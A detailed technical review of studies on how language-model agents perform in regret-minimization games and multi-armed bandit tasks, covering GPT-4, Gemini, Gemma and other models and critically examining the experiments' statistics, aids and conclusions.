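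The p-values of the trend test also assume that successive changes in average regret are independent. They are not strictly independent, because the average includes all earlier rounds, so one round with high regret raises it and makes falls more likely for many rounds afterwards. In the *Supplementary Materials for “Do LLM Agents Have Regret?”*, the researchers acknowledge the assumption and report that the correlations in their data were small, so they treat the p-values as approximate. Even if the correlations are small, the main problem remains that average regret can fall towards a positive number instead of zero. The researchers say that their test is weaker than a test of whether average regret tends to zero.

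The p-value reported with the regression test appears to be for the null hypothesis that the exponent is 0, since it is 1.0 for one player whose fitted exponent is 0.0. A low p-value would therefore be evidence that regret grew. A test for sublinear growth would have to compare the exponent with 1.

The loss sequences were also fairly easy. Uniform and Gaussian losses come from fixed distributions, where follow-the-leader does well even though it is not a no-regret algorithm. It also does well on linear trends, where its regret is at most 20 however long the run. This is because, with full-information feedback, its regret increases only when the leader changes, by at most 10 each time, and on a linear trend the leader changes at most once after the first round.

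Good results on three of the four kinds of losses therefore do not distinguish a no-regret algorithm from follow-the-leader. GPT-4 sometimes beat FTRL and FTPL, but this is less impressive because those algorithms are designed to protect against hard sequences, which slightly raises their regret on easy ones. No number of successes on sampled sequences can establish a guarantee that has to hold for every sequence. Park and colleagues say they do not aim to settle whether current models are no-regret learners.

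### Matrix games

In the repeated games, copies of a model played one another for 25 rounds. The researchers ran each of six types of two-player games 20 times, and used 50 randomly generated games for three players and another 50 for four. In the random games, every payoff was a random number between 0 and 10.

In the two-player games, each player has two actions and payoffs range from 1 to 4:

- **Win-win:** both players have the same payoffs and can both reach 4.
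- **Prisoner's dilemma:** mutual defection pays each player 2 and mutual cooperation pays each 3.
- **Unfair:** play settles where one player gets 4 and the other gets 2.
- **Second-best:** play settles where both players get 3.
- **Biased:** play can settle in two places, and each player prefers a different one.
- **Cyclic:** whatever the two players do, one of them would gain by switching, so no pair of fixed actions is stable.

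GPT-4's fitted exponents were 0.63 in two-player games, 0.69 in three-player games and 0.80 in four-player games. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were 0.90, 0.90 and 0.93. Park and colleagues report that the models had lower regret than FTRL and FTPL in most games. GPT-4 did about equally well whether the opening line described the task as a matrix game, a multi-armed bandit or a general decision problem.

Several of these games are easy for a learner. In the first four types, at least one player has an action that is never worse than the alternative, whatever the opponent does. Once that player settles on it, each of the other player's actions has the same loss in every round. Only the cyclic game has no fixed pair of actions that play could settle on. The researchers report the six types together, so GPT-4's regret in the cyclic game alone is unknown.

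The two tests can also conflict for the same player. The researchers show results for all 42 players in twelve of the random games. Nine fail the trend test at the usual 5% level, but eight of those nine have fitted exponents of 0.66 or lower. Average regret has little room to fall steadily when regret stays near zero or becomes negative.

Park and colleagues conclude from the low regret that such models can reach a coarse correlated equilibrium in the long run. That would follow if regret remained sublinear, but 25 rounds are too few to establish that it does. Even then, low regret would not guarantee high payoffs, for example in the prisoner's dilemma.

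### A trap for follow-the-leader

Park and colleagues then looked for sequences that would make regret grow linearly, starting with a textbook example on which follow-the-leader fails. The table shows the first five rounds for options A and B.

| Round | Total losses before the round (A, B) | Follow-the-leader picks | Losses in the round (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | either | 5, 0 |
| 2 | 5, 0 | B | 0, 10 |
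| 3 | 5, 10 | A | 10, 0 |
| 4 | 15, 10 | B | 0, 10 |
| 5 | 15, 20 | A | 10, 0 |

The loss of 5 in round 1 puts B ahead just before B loses 10. From then on, each loss of 10 puts the other option ahead just before that option loses 10. Follow-the-leader therefore loses 10 in every round from round 2, while each option loses 10 only every other round. After 25 rounds, follow-the-leader's regret is about 120, and it keeps growing by about 5 per round.

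GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had low regret on this sequence. Park and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 noticing the alternation and predicting the next loss. GPT-4 had the whole list of losses in order, whereas follow-the-leader uses only the totals. However, low regret here is weak evidence of prediction, because an agent that tossed a coin every round would have an expected regret of only 2.5 after 25 rounds. An agent that predicted every loss from round 2 would have a regret of about −120, but GPT-4's regret stayed much closer to zero.

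A 500-round sequence gives stronger evidence. The loss of 10 alternates between A and B for the first 100 or 200 rounds, after which A always has a loss of 10 and B has none. With the raw history, GPT-4's regret fell well below zero during the alternation, which tossing a coin cannot achieve. GPT-4 adjusted its choices after the change.

GPT-4 did much worse when given only the total loss of each option, with far higher regret than FTRL or FTPL. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found the opposite in the five-armed bandit, where they judged a summary necessary for reliable exploration. In a stochastic bandit, the order of past rewards doesn't help predict the next one, so counts and averages keep the information the agent needs. In the alternating sequence, each option has a total loss of 500 after 100 rounds, so the agent needs the order to predict which option will lose next.

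Park and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵⁷ for the difference between the two kinds of history. This probably overstates the certainty, because repeated runs would be nearly identical with fixed losses and a temperature of 0, and the regret in successive rounds of one run is not independent.

### Noisy alternation and an adaptive adversary

The researchers added noise to the alternating sequence to make the pattern harder to predict. In round t, one option has a random loss between 9 and 10. The other has a loss of 25/t, capped at 10, which gives 10 in rounds 1 and 2, about 8.3 in round 3, 5 in round 5 and 1 in round 25. The two options swap roles every round.

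GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed on this sequence, with trend-test p-values of 1.0 and fitted exponents of 1.96 and 2.0. The exponents are this high because the gap between the options widens during the run, so each mistake adds more regret than the one before. Regret cannot grow with the square of t for long when losses are bounded.

The alternation is still perfectly regular from round 3 on, with one option having the lower loss in every odd round and the other in every even round. Follow-the-leader would pick the wrong option every time from round 4, because the widening gap always puts the option that just had the lower loss in the lead. GPT-4's results are what one would expect from an agent that missed the alternation and leaned towards the option with the lower total loss.

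The adaptive adversary is simpler. After GPT-4 states its probabilities, the researchers assign a loss of 10 to the option with the higher probability and 0 to the other. There is no pattern for GPT-4 to find in advance, because each loss depends on its latest answer.

An agent that always leans towards one option has linear regret against this adversary. If the higher probability in round t is p, the agent's expected loss is 10p. The two options' losses add up to 10 per round, so the better option's total loss is at most 5T after T rounds. The agent's regret is therefore at least the sum of 10(p − ½) over all rounds. An agent that chooses with certainty in every round loses 10 each time and has a regret of at least 125 after 25 rounds. With a constant 80/20 split, its regret is at least 75. To avoid linear regret, the agent has to randomize with probabilities that move closer to even as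 the game gets longer.

FTRL achieves this by responding weakly to small differences between totals. Suppose its learning rate is set for 25 rounds. It begins with equal probabilities, and the adversary assigns the loss of 10 to one option. FTRL then gives the other option a probability of about 0.62. The adversary assigns the next loss to that option, which makes the totals equal again. Repeating this cycle adds about 0.6 per round to FTRL's regret. With a learning rate set for 2,500 rounds, the probability would be only about 0.51, and the regret would grow by about 0.06 per round.

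GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had fitted exponents of 1.13 and 1.08 against the adaptive adversary, compared with 0.51 for FTRL. Neither GPT model passed the trend test. The researchers ran each of the two hard sequences 20 times. Small models they trained to minimize regret did better than GPT-4 on both.

The prompt may have contributed to GPT-4's failure. The standard instructions tell the model that its choices do not affect the rewards, which is false against this adversary. If the researchers kept that wording and GPT-4 relied on it, the model had less reason to hedge. The failure still shows that GPT-4 was not a no-regret learner under that prompt, because a no-regret algorithm hedges regardless of its instructions.

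FTRL also failed the trend test on both hard sequences, with a p-value of 0.42 each time, and its exponent on the noisy sequence was 0.98. FTRL with a suitable learning rate is provably no-regret, so failing these tests over 25 rounds does not prove linear regret. The adaptive-adversary argument is more reliable because it does not depend on a fitted curve. Any agent that keeps the probability of its more likely action above one half by a fixed amount will have linear regret against that adversary.

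### An explanation from training on human choices

Park and colleagues also propose a reason why a model trained to predict text might behave like a no-regret algorithm. They start with quantal response, an economic model of human choice in which people pick the option that looks best after random noise shifts each option's value, so they usually pick good options but sometimes make mistakes. A person who chooses this way based on total past losses is following FTPL.

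The researchers then describe how training on text could produce this rule. Suppose a person chooses among options that each have a fixed true loss, and a text contains several noisy observations of those losses, followed by the option that is truly best for that person. In their example, the text records that a user clicked movie A three times, movie B eight times and movie C five times, and then chose movie B as their favorite in a survey. The clicks are imperfect evidence of the user's taste, which the survey answer reflects directly.

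A model that learned to predict such texts perfectly would give each option the probability that it is best, given the observations. Suppose each option's true loss has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance σ², and each observation adds independent normal noise with the same variance. After t observations with total L(a), the true loss of option a has a normal distribution with mean L(a)/(t + 1) and variance σ²/(t + 1). Thompson sampling draws a loss for each option from its distribution and picks the option with the smallest draw, so it chooses each option with the probability that it is best.

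Multiplying all the draws by t + 1 does not change which is smallest. The rule is therefore the same as picking the option with the smallest value of

L(a) + σ√(t + 1) · ε(a),

where ε(a) is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. This is FTPL with noise that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. For example, suppose σ is 2 and one of two options has a total loss 10 points lower than the other. The rule picks it with probability 0.76 after 24 rounds and 0.64 after 99 rounds, because the same lead is weaker evidence in a longer history.

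This rule has regret at most of order √(T log K) on every sequence of bounded losses. A model that learns from texts in which the true losses never change could therefore still have a regret guarantee against adversarial losses.

The argument needs strong assumptions. The texts must name the truly best option, the noise must be normal and independent, and the model must learn the distribution of the texts perfectly. Park and colleagues show that the prior can take other forms with modestly higher regret, and that the assumptions need to hold only for text relevant to a decision-making prompt. They still call their explanation hypothetical, partly because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data. The theory also doesn't cover the further training GPT-4 had after it learned to predict text, or the written reasoning it often produced before answering in these experiments.

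The researchers tested the explanation on GPT-4's choices by estimating the noise level σ from half of the data on the four original kinds of losses and predicting the other half. The fitted rule had an average regret close to GPT-4's, with exponents of 0.51 and 0.46. This supports the explanation only weakly, since different rules can have similar regret on easy sequences.

The same rule did not predict GPT-4's behavior on the noisy alternating sequence or against the adaptive adversary, even when Park and colleagues fitted a separate noise level for every round. They suggest that GPT-4 can imitate FTPL but does not always do so. FTPL also cannot explain how GPT-4 exploited regular alternation, because it uses only total losses and ignores their order. They explain that case by in-context learning, in which each past round is an example of a loss that followed a known history, and GPT-4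 may learn from these examples to predict the next loss.

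## BanditBench: what summaries, algorithmic hints and demonstrations change

GPT-4's one success on the five-armed bandit depended on a program that summarized the history. *EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of help on a larger set of tasks called BanditBench. Some of these aids do part of the model's work, so a better result may come from the aid rather than from better exploration by the model.

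### Eighteen tasks

BanditBench contains 16 multi-armed bandits, one for each combination of four features:

- The rewards are 0 or 1, or follow a normal distribution.
- The best arm is easy or hard to identify.
- There are 5 or 20 arms.
- The arms are videos with meaningless names such as "Video AA", or clothes with names such as "Supreme Sylvan Sandals".

With rewards of 0 or 1, the gaps are the same as in the GPT-4 experiment, 0.5 for easy tasks and 0.2 for hard ones. With normally distributed rewards, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 or 3. By the paper's definition, however, the spread of the arms' means grows with the noise, so these two versions are the same problem in different units.

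One passage in the paper gives 10 and 30 arms for the bandits, with 200 and 1,000 rounds, but the appendix and results give 5 and 20 arms. Ten and 30 are the numbers of films in two further tasks, both contextual bandits. In each of 200 rounds, a new user arrives and the model recommends a film. The prompt describes the user's age, sex, occupation and county, and gives five numbers that represent the user's taste. The researchers derived these numbers from about a million real film ratings and simulated each user's rating as a linear function of them. They chose this design because their benchmark, LinUCB, the contextual version of UCB, assumes linear rewards.

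The models are Google's small open models Gemma-2B and Gemma-9B, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro. All four date from 2024 and are several generations old. Only the Gemini models did the film tasks. The prompts include advice to balance exploration and exploitation. Those with raw history also include an instruction not to give any explanation, but GPT-4's successful prompt included repeated requests for written reasoning.

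### What a win-rate hides

Rewards in these tasks have different scales, so Nie and colleagues report win-rates instead of averages. They run each agent 30 times on each task and compare its total rewards with those of every other agent. An agent wins a comparison if its average is higher and the difference is significant at the 5% level in a t-test. Its win-rate is the percentage of comparisons it wins across all opponents and tasks.

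The win-rate doesn't reflect the margin of a win, and it counts ties as losses. It also depends on which other agents are included. The bandit tasks compare UCB and 32 combinations of model and aid, 14 of which use a Gemma model. An agent that beat all the Gemma agents on every task and tied with everyone else would have a win-rate of 44%. The film tasks have only 15 agents, so each win-rate is based on 28 comparisons and a single win adds 3.6 percentage points.

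The table shows win-rates in percent. For demonstrations and fine-tuning, it gives the best version of each. UCB's win-rate is 90.6 in the bandits, and LinUCB's is 96.4 in the film tasks.

| Aid | Gemma-2B | Gemma-9B | Flash | Pro | Flash, films | Pro, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 7.6 | 10.5 | 27.7 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Summary | 10.5 | 5.3 | 34.8 | 60.0 | – | – |
| UCB's terms | 4.9 | 4.1 | 32.2 | 59.6 | 46.4 | 64.3 |
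| UCB demonstrations | 4.7 | 9.2 | 50.2 | 56.4 | 60.7 | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuning on UCB runs | – | – | 65.6 | – | 89.3 | – |

### Summaries and UCB's two terms

The summary raised Pro's win-rate from 45.5 to 60.0 and Flash's from 27.7 to 34.8. A program computes the counts and averages in the summary, but the model still has to decide when to explore by trying a rarely chosen arm again.

In the next aid, which Nie and colleagues call algorithm-guided support, a program computes both of UCB's terms for every arm. These are the average reward, or exploitation value, and the exploration bonus, here c√(ln t / n) with an adjustable weight c. Suppose that after 100 rounds one arm has an average of 0.6 from 40 trials and another has 0.5 from 4 trials. With c = 1, their bonuses are 0.34 and 1.07, so the totals are 0.94 and 1.57, and UCB picks the arm with fewer trials.

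A model that added the two numbers for each arm and picked the arm with the highest total would make the same choices as UCB, and all of its exploration would come from the scaffold. Pro's win-rate of 59.6, against 90.6 for UCB, implies that it often did not do this. The prompts that Nie and colleagues reproduce label the two numbers but do not tell the model to add them.

UCB's exploration bonus seems to have added little in the bandits. The PyPI page for the *BanditBench* software lists UCB's terms as an addition to the summary, which already contains the average rewards, so the bonus is the only new information. No model's overall win-rate rose when it was added. Nie and colleagues stress that UCB's terms helped in the tasks with 20 arms, where Flash's win-rate rose from 21.9 with raw history to 37.9, and Pro's from 43.0 to 51.6. With a plain summary alone, Flash reached 34.0 on those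 tasks.

In the film tasks, UCB's terms raised Flash from 0.0 to 46.4 and Pro from 7.1 to 64.3. Most of this help probably came from predicted ratings and not from guidance about exploration. For each film, the program fits a regression of past ratings on users' taste numbers and gives the model a predicted rating for the current user. It also computes the bonus

c√(xᵀ(DᵀD + I)⁻¹x),

where x holds the current user's five taste numbers, D holds those of the users who have already received that film, and I is the identity matrix. The taste numbers are tiny, mostly between 0.001 and 0.03 in size, so DᵀD is negligible beside I and the bonus is almost the same for every film.

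The prompt in the paper's appendix confirms this. One user has an exploration value of 0.018 for all ten films and the next has 0.008 for all ten, including the film the model has just recommended. If the users in that prompt are typical, recommending one film to all 200 users would lower its exploration value by less than a tenth. The film results therefore show that Flash and Pro can use a program's predictions, but they are weak evidence that either model explores.

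### How often the models found the best arm

Nie and colleagues also report which arms the models chose in bandits with rewards of 0 or 1. The figures run to 1,000 rounds, so they probably come from the tasks with 20 arms, where random choice would pick the best arm 5% of the time. The value for the least-chosen arm is defined as in the GPT-4 experiment, where perfectly even choices would give 100%.

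| Agent | Best arm, first 100 rounds | Best arm, all 1,000 rounds | Least-chosen arm, first 100 rounds | Least-chosen arm, all 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 32.7% | 65.0% | 82.3% | 15.3% |
| Flash with summary | 9.3% | 10.7% | 10.2% | 1.1% |
| Flash with UCB's terms | 14.4% | 16.8% | 11.3% | 1.1% |
| Pro with summary | 15.1% | 23.5% | 79.0% | 10.5% |
| Pro with UCB's terms | 11.9% | 23.9% | 73.8% | 9.5% |

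Flash hardly improved with experience. With 20 arms, it had tried its least-chosen arm about 0.5 times on average after 100 rounds, so in at least half of the runs it had never tried at least one arm. After 1,000 rounds the average was still about 0.5.

Pro began much more like UCB. After 100 rounds, its least-chosen arm had about four trials, the same as UCB's. By round 1,000, that count had risen by only about one for Pro, compared with three to four for UCB. Pro tried all the arms a few times and then largely stopped exploring, and from round 500 on it chose the best arm only about a quarter of the time. A win-rate of 60.0 doesn't show this, because an agent that usually chooses the wrong arm can still beat most of the other agents if they are weak.

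### Demonstrations of UCB

Nie and colleagues also show the model how a good algorithm behaves by putting five example runs of UCB in the prompt, before the current history. The examples come from other bandits, so the model cannot copy the choices and has to work out the rule behind them.

With summarized histories, demonstrations raised Flash's win-rate in the bandits from 34.8 to 50.2 but lowered Pro's from 60.0 to 56.4. (The appendix shows that these demonstrations contained summaries, although the main results table labels them as containing UCB's terms.) With raw histories, demonstrations barely changed Flash's win-rate and lowered Pro's from 45.5 to 39.1. Demonstrations from the easiest bandit worked better than those from the hardest.

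Nie and colleagues suggest that the examples disrupted the larger model's written reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the demonstration prompts in their appendix, which forbid any explanation. The examples may instead have confused the model. In one prompt, each example lists items of clothing but is followed by a question about which video to choose, with A to E as the only allowed answers.

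Demonstrations hurt Pro even more in the film tasks, where its win-rate fell from 64.3 to 25.0. The appendix shows that Pro's demonstrations left out the UCB terms that its current history included. Flash's win-rate was 60.7 when its demonstrations included the terms and 42.9 when it had the same mismatch as Pro, slightly below the 46.4 it reached without demonstrations.

### Fine-tuning on UCB's choices

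Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Flash to predict UCB's next choice from the history of the run so far. They used 50 UCB runs from either the easiest or the hardest bandit, with reward distributions that differed from those in the tests.

Flash reached a win-rate of 65.6 after training on raw histories from the hardest bandit, higher than Pro reached with any aid. Training on the easiest bandit gave Flash a win-rate of 54.5. That version had trained with only five arms, but it scored 48.4 on the 20-arm tasks, compared with 34.0 for untrained Flash with a summary.

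The fine-tuned model was trained on UCB's choices, but on new bandits it received only the raw history and had to explore without help from an algorithm. Nie and colleagues do not report how often it chose the best arm, so we cannot tell from its win-rate how closely it followed UCB.

When the training data included UCB's terms, Flash's win-rate reached only 28.3 after training on the hardest bandit and 10.4 after training on the easiest. These low scores are difficult to explain. The paper suggests that raw histories contain more detail to learn from, but UCB's choice depends only on the sum of its two terms, so a model given those terms should not need the detail. In the film tasks, training with the terms brought Flash's win-rate to 89.3, close to LinUCB's 96.4. Without the terms in the prompt, the fine-tuned model reached only 28.6.

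### Fitting a curve to regret

To see how regret grew over time, Nie and colleagues fitted each agent's cumulative regret after T rounds with the function

f(T) = A(ln T)^α / Δ + βT + B,

where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next, and A and B set the curve's scale and starting level. The parameter β is the regret that the agent keeps adding in every round. With a gap of 0.2, a β of 0.05 corresponds to choosing a bad arm in a quarter of rounds indefinitely. If β is 0, regret is sublinear, and α determines how fast it grows. UCB's logarithmic guarantee corresponds to an α of 1 and a β of 0.

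By this measure, Pro came close to sublinear regret with a summary or UCB's terms, and fine-tuned Flash achieved it with a lower α. The Gemma models had linear regret with nearly every aid. On the harder bandits, far fewer agents had a β of 0.

A β of 0 is weak evidence of sublinear regret if α is large. With α at about 5.7, the logarithmic term grows tenfold between rounds 100 and 1,000, as a straight line through zero would, so the two are hard to tell apart in a run of this length. Pro's choices are also evidence against sublinear regret on the long tasks. The share of rounds in which it chose the best arm stayed at about 25% from round 250 to round 1,000, so its regret was still growing at a nearly constant rate.

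### DORA Explorer and its timetable

Some later aids take over part of the choice itself. The method in *DORA Explorer* has three steps:

1. The model lists several possible actions.
2. A program scores each action by how probable the model considers its wording. The score is 0.8 times the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), minus 0.2 times the variance of those log-probabilities, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
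3. The program draws an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × score).

When λ is 0, every action on the list is equally likely. In the bandit experiments, λ rises to 40 on a fixed schedule, slowly at first. Halfway through a run it is only about 3, so an action whose score is 0.5 higher than another's is 4.6 times as likely. Three quarters of the way through, λ is about 11, and the same action is about 280 times as likely.

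The researchers tested Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on the hard five-armed bandit for 500 rounds, always with a summary of the history. At temperature 0 and without DORA, its average regret was 90.0, the same as an agent would get if it chose a single wrong arm throughout 18 of the 20 runs. With DORA, it had no suffix failures and its regret was 28.7, compared with 17.6 for UCB, 25.7 for Thompson sampling and 48.5 for the greedy rule.

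Raising the temperature to 1.5 also eliminated suffix failures and reduced regret to 34.6, so randomness alone accounted for much of the improvement in 500-round runs. DORA's advantage over high temperature was larger in 200-round runs, where regret was 15.3 with DORA and 28.5 without it. On a nine-armed bandit, DORA's regret of 45.9 was about the same as the greedy rule's 46.7. Tuning DORA's settings on the five-armed bandit may have favored it there.

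In these bandits, the scaffold sets how much to explore. Its schedule moves from exploration to exploitation at the same pace whether the early rewards were clear or misleading, and setting it requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. The model ranks the arms, and its ranking becomes useful once the random early choices have produced reliable averages for the summary.

The model has a larger role in the text games that make up DORA's main test, where it decides at each step whether to explore and also chooses λ. On a set of cooking games, Qwen-2.5 7B, another small model, scored 45.4 this way and 29.2 with a plain prompt. It scored 15.3 when the program picked at random from the listed actions instead of using the scores, and 5.8 in a single run with the fixed schedule. However, DORA needs access to token probabilities, which most commercial models do not provide.

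### Algorithms built from language models

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, distinguish between a language model that implements an algorithm itself and a design in which someone chooses a known exploration method and gives individual steps of it to a model.

*When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) describes a simple version based on UCB. The model predicts each arm's reward several times, and a program picks the arm with the highest sum of the average prediction and the standard deviation of the predictions. The program handles exploration, but it depends on the model's predictions varying more for unfamiliar arms. If the model repeats the same prediction for an arm every time, the standard deviation is zero, and if this happens for all arms, the rule becomes greedy and picks the arm with the highest predicted reward.

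The spread of the predictions can also reflect randomness in the rewards. If an arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, its rewards have a standard deviation of 0.49 however well the agent knows the arm, so a bonus based on total spread may not shrink as the agent learns. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) separates uncertainty about the arm from randomness in its rewards. In its bandit tests of 200 rounds, a bonus based only on uncertainty about the arm generally gave more consistent results.

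Arumugam and Griffiths used posterior sampling, which in a bandit is the same as Thompson sampling. They gave GPT-4o three roles. In the first, the model keeps a written description of what the agent believes about each arm and updates it after every reward. In the second, it reads the description and writes one plausible average reward for each arm. In the third, it picks the arm with the highest value. They did not tell the model to explore in any of the prompts.

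On the hard five-armed bandit, GPT-4o counted the rewards correctly and had little trouble picking the highest value, but it was weaker at drawing the plausible values. At a temperature of 1 or below, the draws often favored whichever arm had produced a reward most often so far, which made the agent nearly greedy. At 1.2 the draws varied more, and average regret over 100 rounds was lower than that of ordinary Thompson sampling. Arumugam and Griffiths caution against reading much into this, since they ran only 20 trials. There is also no practical reason to use a language model for this bandit, because a program can make the same draws exactly with very little computation.

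Another of their experiments shows how much exploration depends on the surrounding algorithm. One of ten arms always pays 1 and the other nine pay nothing. An eleventh arm pays a smaller amount that reveals which of the ten pays 1. A sensible agent tries the eleventh arm once and then always chooses the arm that pays 1. Thompson sampling never tries the eleventh arm, because it picks only arms that might be the best, and the agent built on posterior sampling had the same limitation. The researchers then asked the model to estimate each arm's expected regret and how much the agent would learn from choosing it, and had a program weigh the two. This agent began with the eleventh arm in all ten trials.

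Building an algorithm from language models is more useful when the agent's beliefs are hard to express as a table of numbers. In Wordle, posterior sampling with GPT-4o had lower regret than three other agent designs using the same model. Even with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, the best of those three designs had no statistically significant advantage over posterior sampling with GPT-4o.

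The algorithm cannot make up for a model that performs its steps badly. In RiverSwim, a standard test of exploration, an agent can take a tiny reward at one end of a river or swim against the current towards a much larger one, with a 35% chance of advancing per attempt. On a river with three positions, posterior sampling had nearly linear regret with GPT-4o, but did about as well as the conventional version with o1-mini, an early reasoning model. With four positions, regret was linear even with o1-mini. The model often failed to plan far enough ahead and settled for the tiny reward, even when the sampled description of the river was accurate.

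## Gemma 2: greedy choice, repetition and the gap between knowing and doing

On BanditBench's longer tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro tried every arm a few times and then largely stopped exploring. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used bandits from the same benchmark to find out why language models choose badly. They tested the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models that Google released in 2024. The paper's 2026 conference version adds models from two other families. All the models are small or medium-sized and several generations old.

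In most runs the arms were coloured buttons. Each button's mean reward was drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and single rewards usually varied around the button's mean with a standard deviation of 1. A run had 5, 10 or 20 buttons and lasted 50 rounds. The prompt contained the raw history and an instruction to reason briefly in writing before choosing.

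### How many arms the models tried

Schmied and colleagues measured exploration by action coverage, the share of arms the agent tried at least once, averaged over 64 bandits. With ten arms, the 2B (2-billion-parameter) model reached 40%, and the 9B and 27B models reached 65%. Without written reasoning, all three reached only about 25%. With 20 arms, even the larger models tried only 45%.

Coverage hardly rose after the first ten rounds, even when the researchers extended the ten-arm runs of the 2B and 27B models to 100 rounds. They attribute this to greediness, because the models gave very high probabilities to arms that had already given high rewards.

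Leaving an arm untried reduces the agent's reward only if that arm is better than the one the agent settles on. In these bandits, the best of ten arms gives a reward of about 1.54 per round on average, and the best of four arms picked at random gives about 1.03. An agent that tried only four arms would therefore lose about 0.5 per round, even if it always chose the best of them. If it tried seven, it would lose about 0.19.

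Coverage also depended on the labels. When the researchers labelled the arms with numbers instead of colours, the 27B model tried almost 90% of the arms when there were ten and 60% when there were 20. Numbers may make it easier to go through the arms in order or to identify those not yet tried.

Coverage flattened out in the same way for the other two families, Meta's Llama 3 (up to 70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (up to 32 billion). With 20 arms, the best Llama model tried 65% of them and the best Qwen model 35%. Larger models usually explored more, but with 10 arms the 7B Qwen model's coverage was 10 percentage points higher than the 14B model's.

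### Whether 50 rounds are enough

With 20 arms, the 9B and 27B models had lower regret than UCB after 50 rounds. Schmied and colleagues call this an artifact of the short run and concede that 50 rounds are too few for 20 arms. UCB starts by trying each arm once, which takes up 40% of the run and adds about 37 to its regret on average. An agent that stops trying new arms after nine avoids more than half of that regret.

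A rough calculation shows when it makes sense to stop exploring. Suppose that rewards have no noise and that the agent has tried nine of the 20 arms once. Its best arm gives about 1.49 on average, while an untried arm gives 0 on average, so trying the other eleven would sacrifice about 16 in reward. It would raise the best available reward to about 1.87, which would add only about 11 over the remaining 30 rounds. With ten arms, of which the agent has tried seven, trying the other three would sacrifice about 4 and add about 7.5 over the remaining 40 rounds. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 shrinks these losses and gains by the same factor if the agent tries each arm once and then keeps the one that gave the highest reward. Further exploration therefore increases total reward on average with ten arms but not with 20.

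Bandit theory also supports the objection. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) studies problems in which the number of arms is at least the square root of the number of rounds, or about seven arms for 50 rounds. Standard UCB explores too much in such problems, and the greedy rule did better in simulations than a variant of UCB designed for many arms. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) likewise found that a greedy rule restricted to a sample of the arms, which leaves some arms untried by design, did best over fairly short runs. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) explains that exploration loses reward in every run, whereas greedy choice loses much only in the runs that lock in on a poor arm.

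Low coverage with 20 arms is therefore weak evidence that the models choose badly. The ten-arm results are stronger evidence, because the models' regret there stayed well above UCB's.

### Repeating the most frequent choice

A model may also repeat a choice because it appears often in the prompt. Schmied and colleagues call this frequency bias and tested for it with artificial histories. They began with 2 to 10 rounds of random choices among ten buttons, then repeated the last choice up to 100 more times. After each history, they measured the probability the model assigned to each button. They counted choosing the most frequent button as greedy if it also had the best record, so a choice counted as "frequent" only when another button in the history had a better record.

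The 2B model favored the most frequent button 96% of the time, while the 27B model did so 14% of the time and mostly made greedy choices instead. More repetitions made the 2B model more certain of its choice and the 27B model less certain.

In an ordinary run, the two biases could reinforce each other. Greedy choice fills the history with one button, and frequency bias then favors that button even after its average has fallen below another's. GPT-4 also kept choosing arms that did not have the best average in the five-armed bandit, but that experiment did not isolate the effect of repetition.

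Some newer models also persist with an early choice. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 chose between two equally good arms. They almost always started with the arm labelled X and, after some early rewards, tended to stay with it. This doesn't reduce the expected reward when the arms are equal. When one arm was better, the models chose it in at least 95% of rounds at low randomness settings, though they seldom rechecked the other.

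### Computing UCB and not following it

Schmied and colleagues also tested whether a model that can work out the right choice then makes it. They call a failure to do so the knowing-doing gap. They used only the 27B model, because the smaller ones struggled with the calculation. Each round went as follows:

1. The model wrote down the UCB algorithm.
2. It counted its trials of each button, computed the average rewards and worked out a UCB value for each button.
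3. It chose a button, under instructions to follow those values.
4. The researchers recomputed the true UCB values. They counted the written reasoning as correct if the same button came out on top, even if the model's numbers were slightly off.
5. They classed the choice as optimal if that button had the highest true value. If it had only the highest value among the buttons already tried, they classed it as greedy.

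A "greedy" choice here is the button with the highest UCB value among those already tried, not the one with the highest average reward. The table shows results as shares of all 3,200 choices in the test, from 50 rounds on each of 64 bandits.

| Written reasoning | Greedy choice | Optimal choice | Other choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% | 90.3% |
| Incorrect | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 9.8% |

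Both versions of the paper give two figures for how often the model chose greedily after correct reasoning, 64% in the introduction and 58% in the results. The introduction is right. The results describe the 58% as a share of the correct cases, but it is a share of all choices, and dividing 58.1% by the 90.3% of choices with correct reasoning gives 64%. By the same calculation, the model chose optimally in 24% of the correct cases. The rate of correct reasoning also varies, from 87% in the main text to 89% in the appendix and 90% in the table.

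An untried button has an infinite UCB value because the formula divides by the number of trials. Once the model has tried every button, the best tried button is also the optimal one, so choosing it counts as optimal. In every greedy choice in the table, therefore, the model passed over an untried button. The test thus measures the same reluctance to try new arms that limits coverage, but under explicit instructions to follow UCB. To reason correctly in those rounds, the model only had to mark the untried buttons as infinite.

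Schmied and colleagues reproduce one such response. The model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It computed values of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, and wrote that all the other buttons had infinite values and could be explored later. It then wrote that green had the highest value, and chose green. (By the model's own formula, the two values should have been 1.58 and 1.62, but an untried button beats both.)

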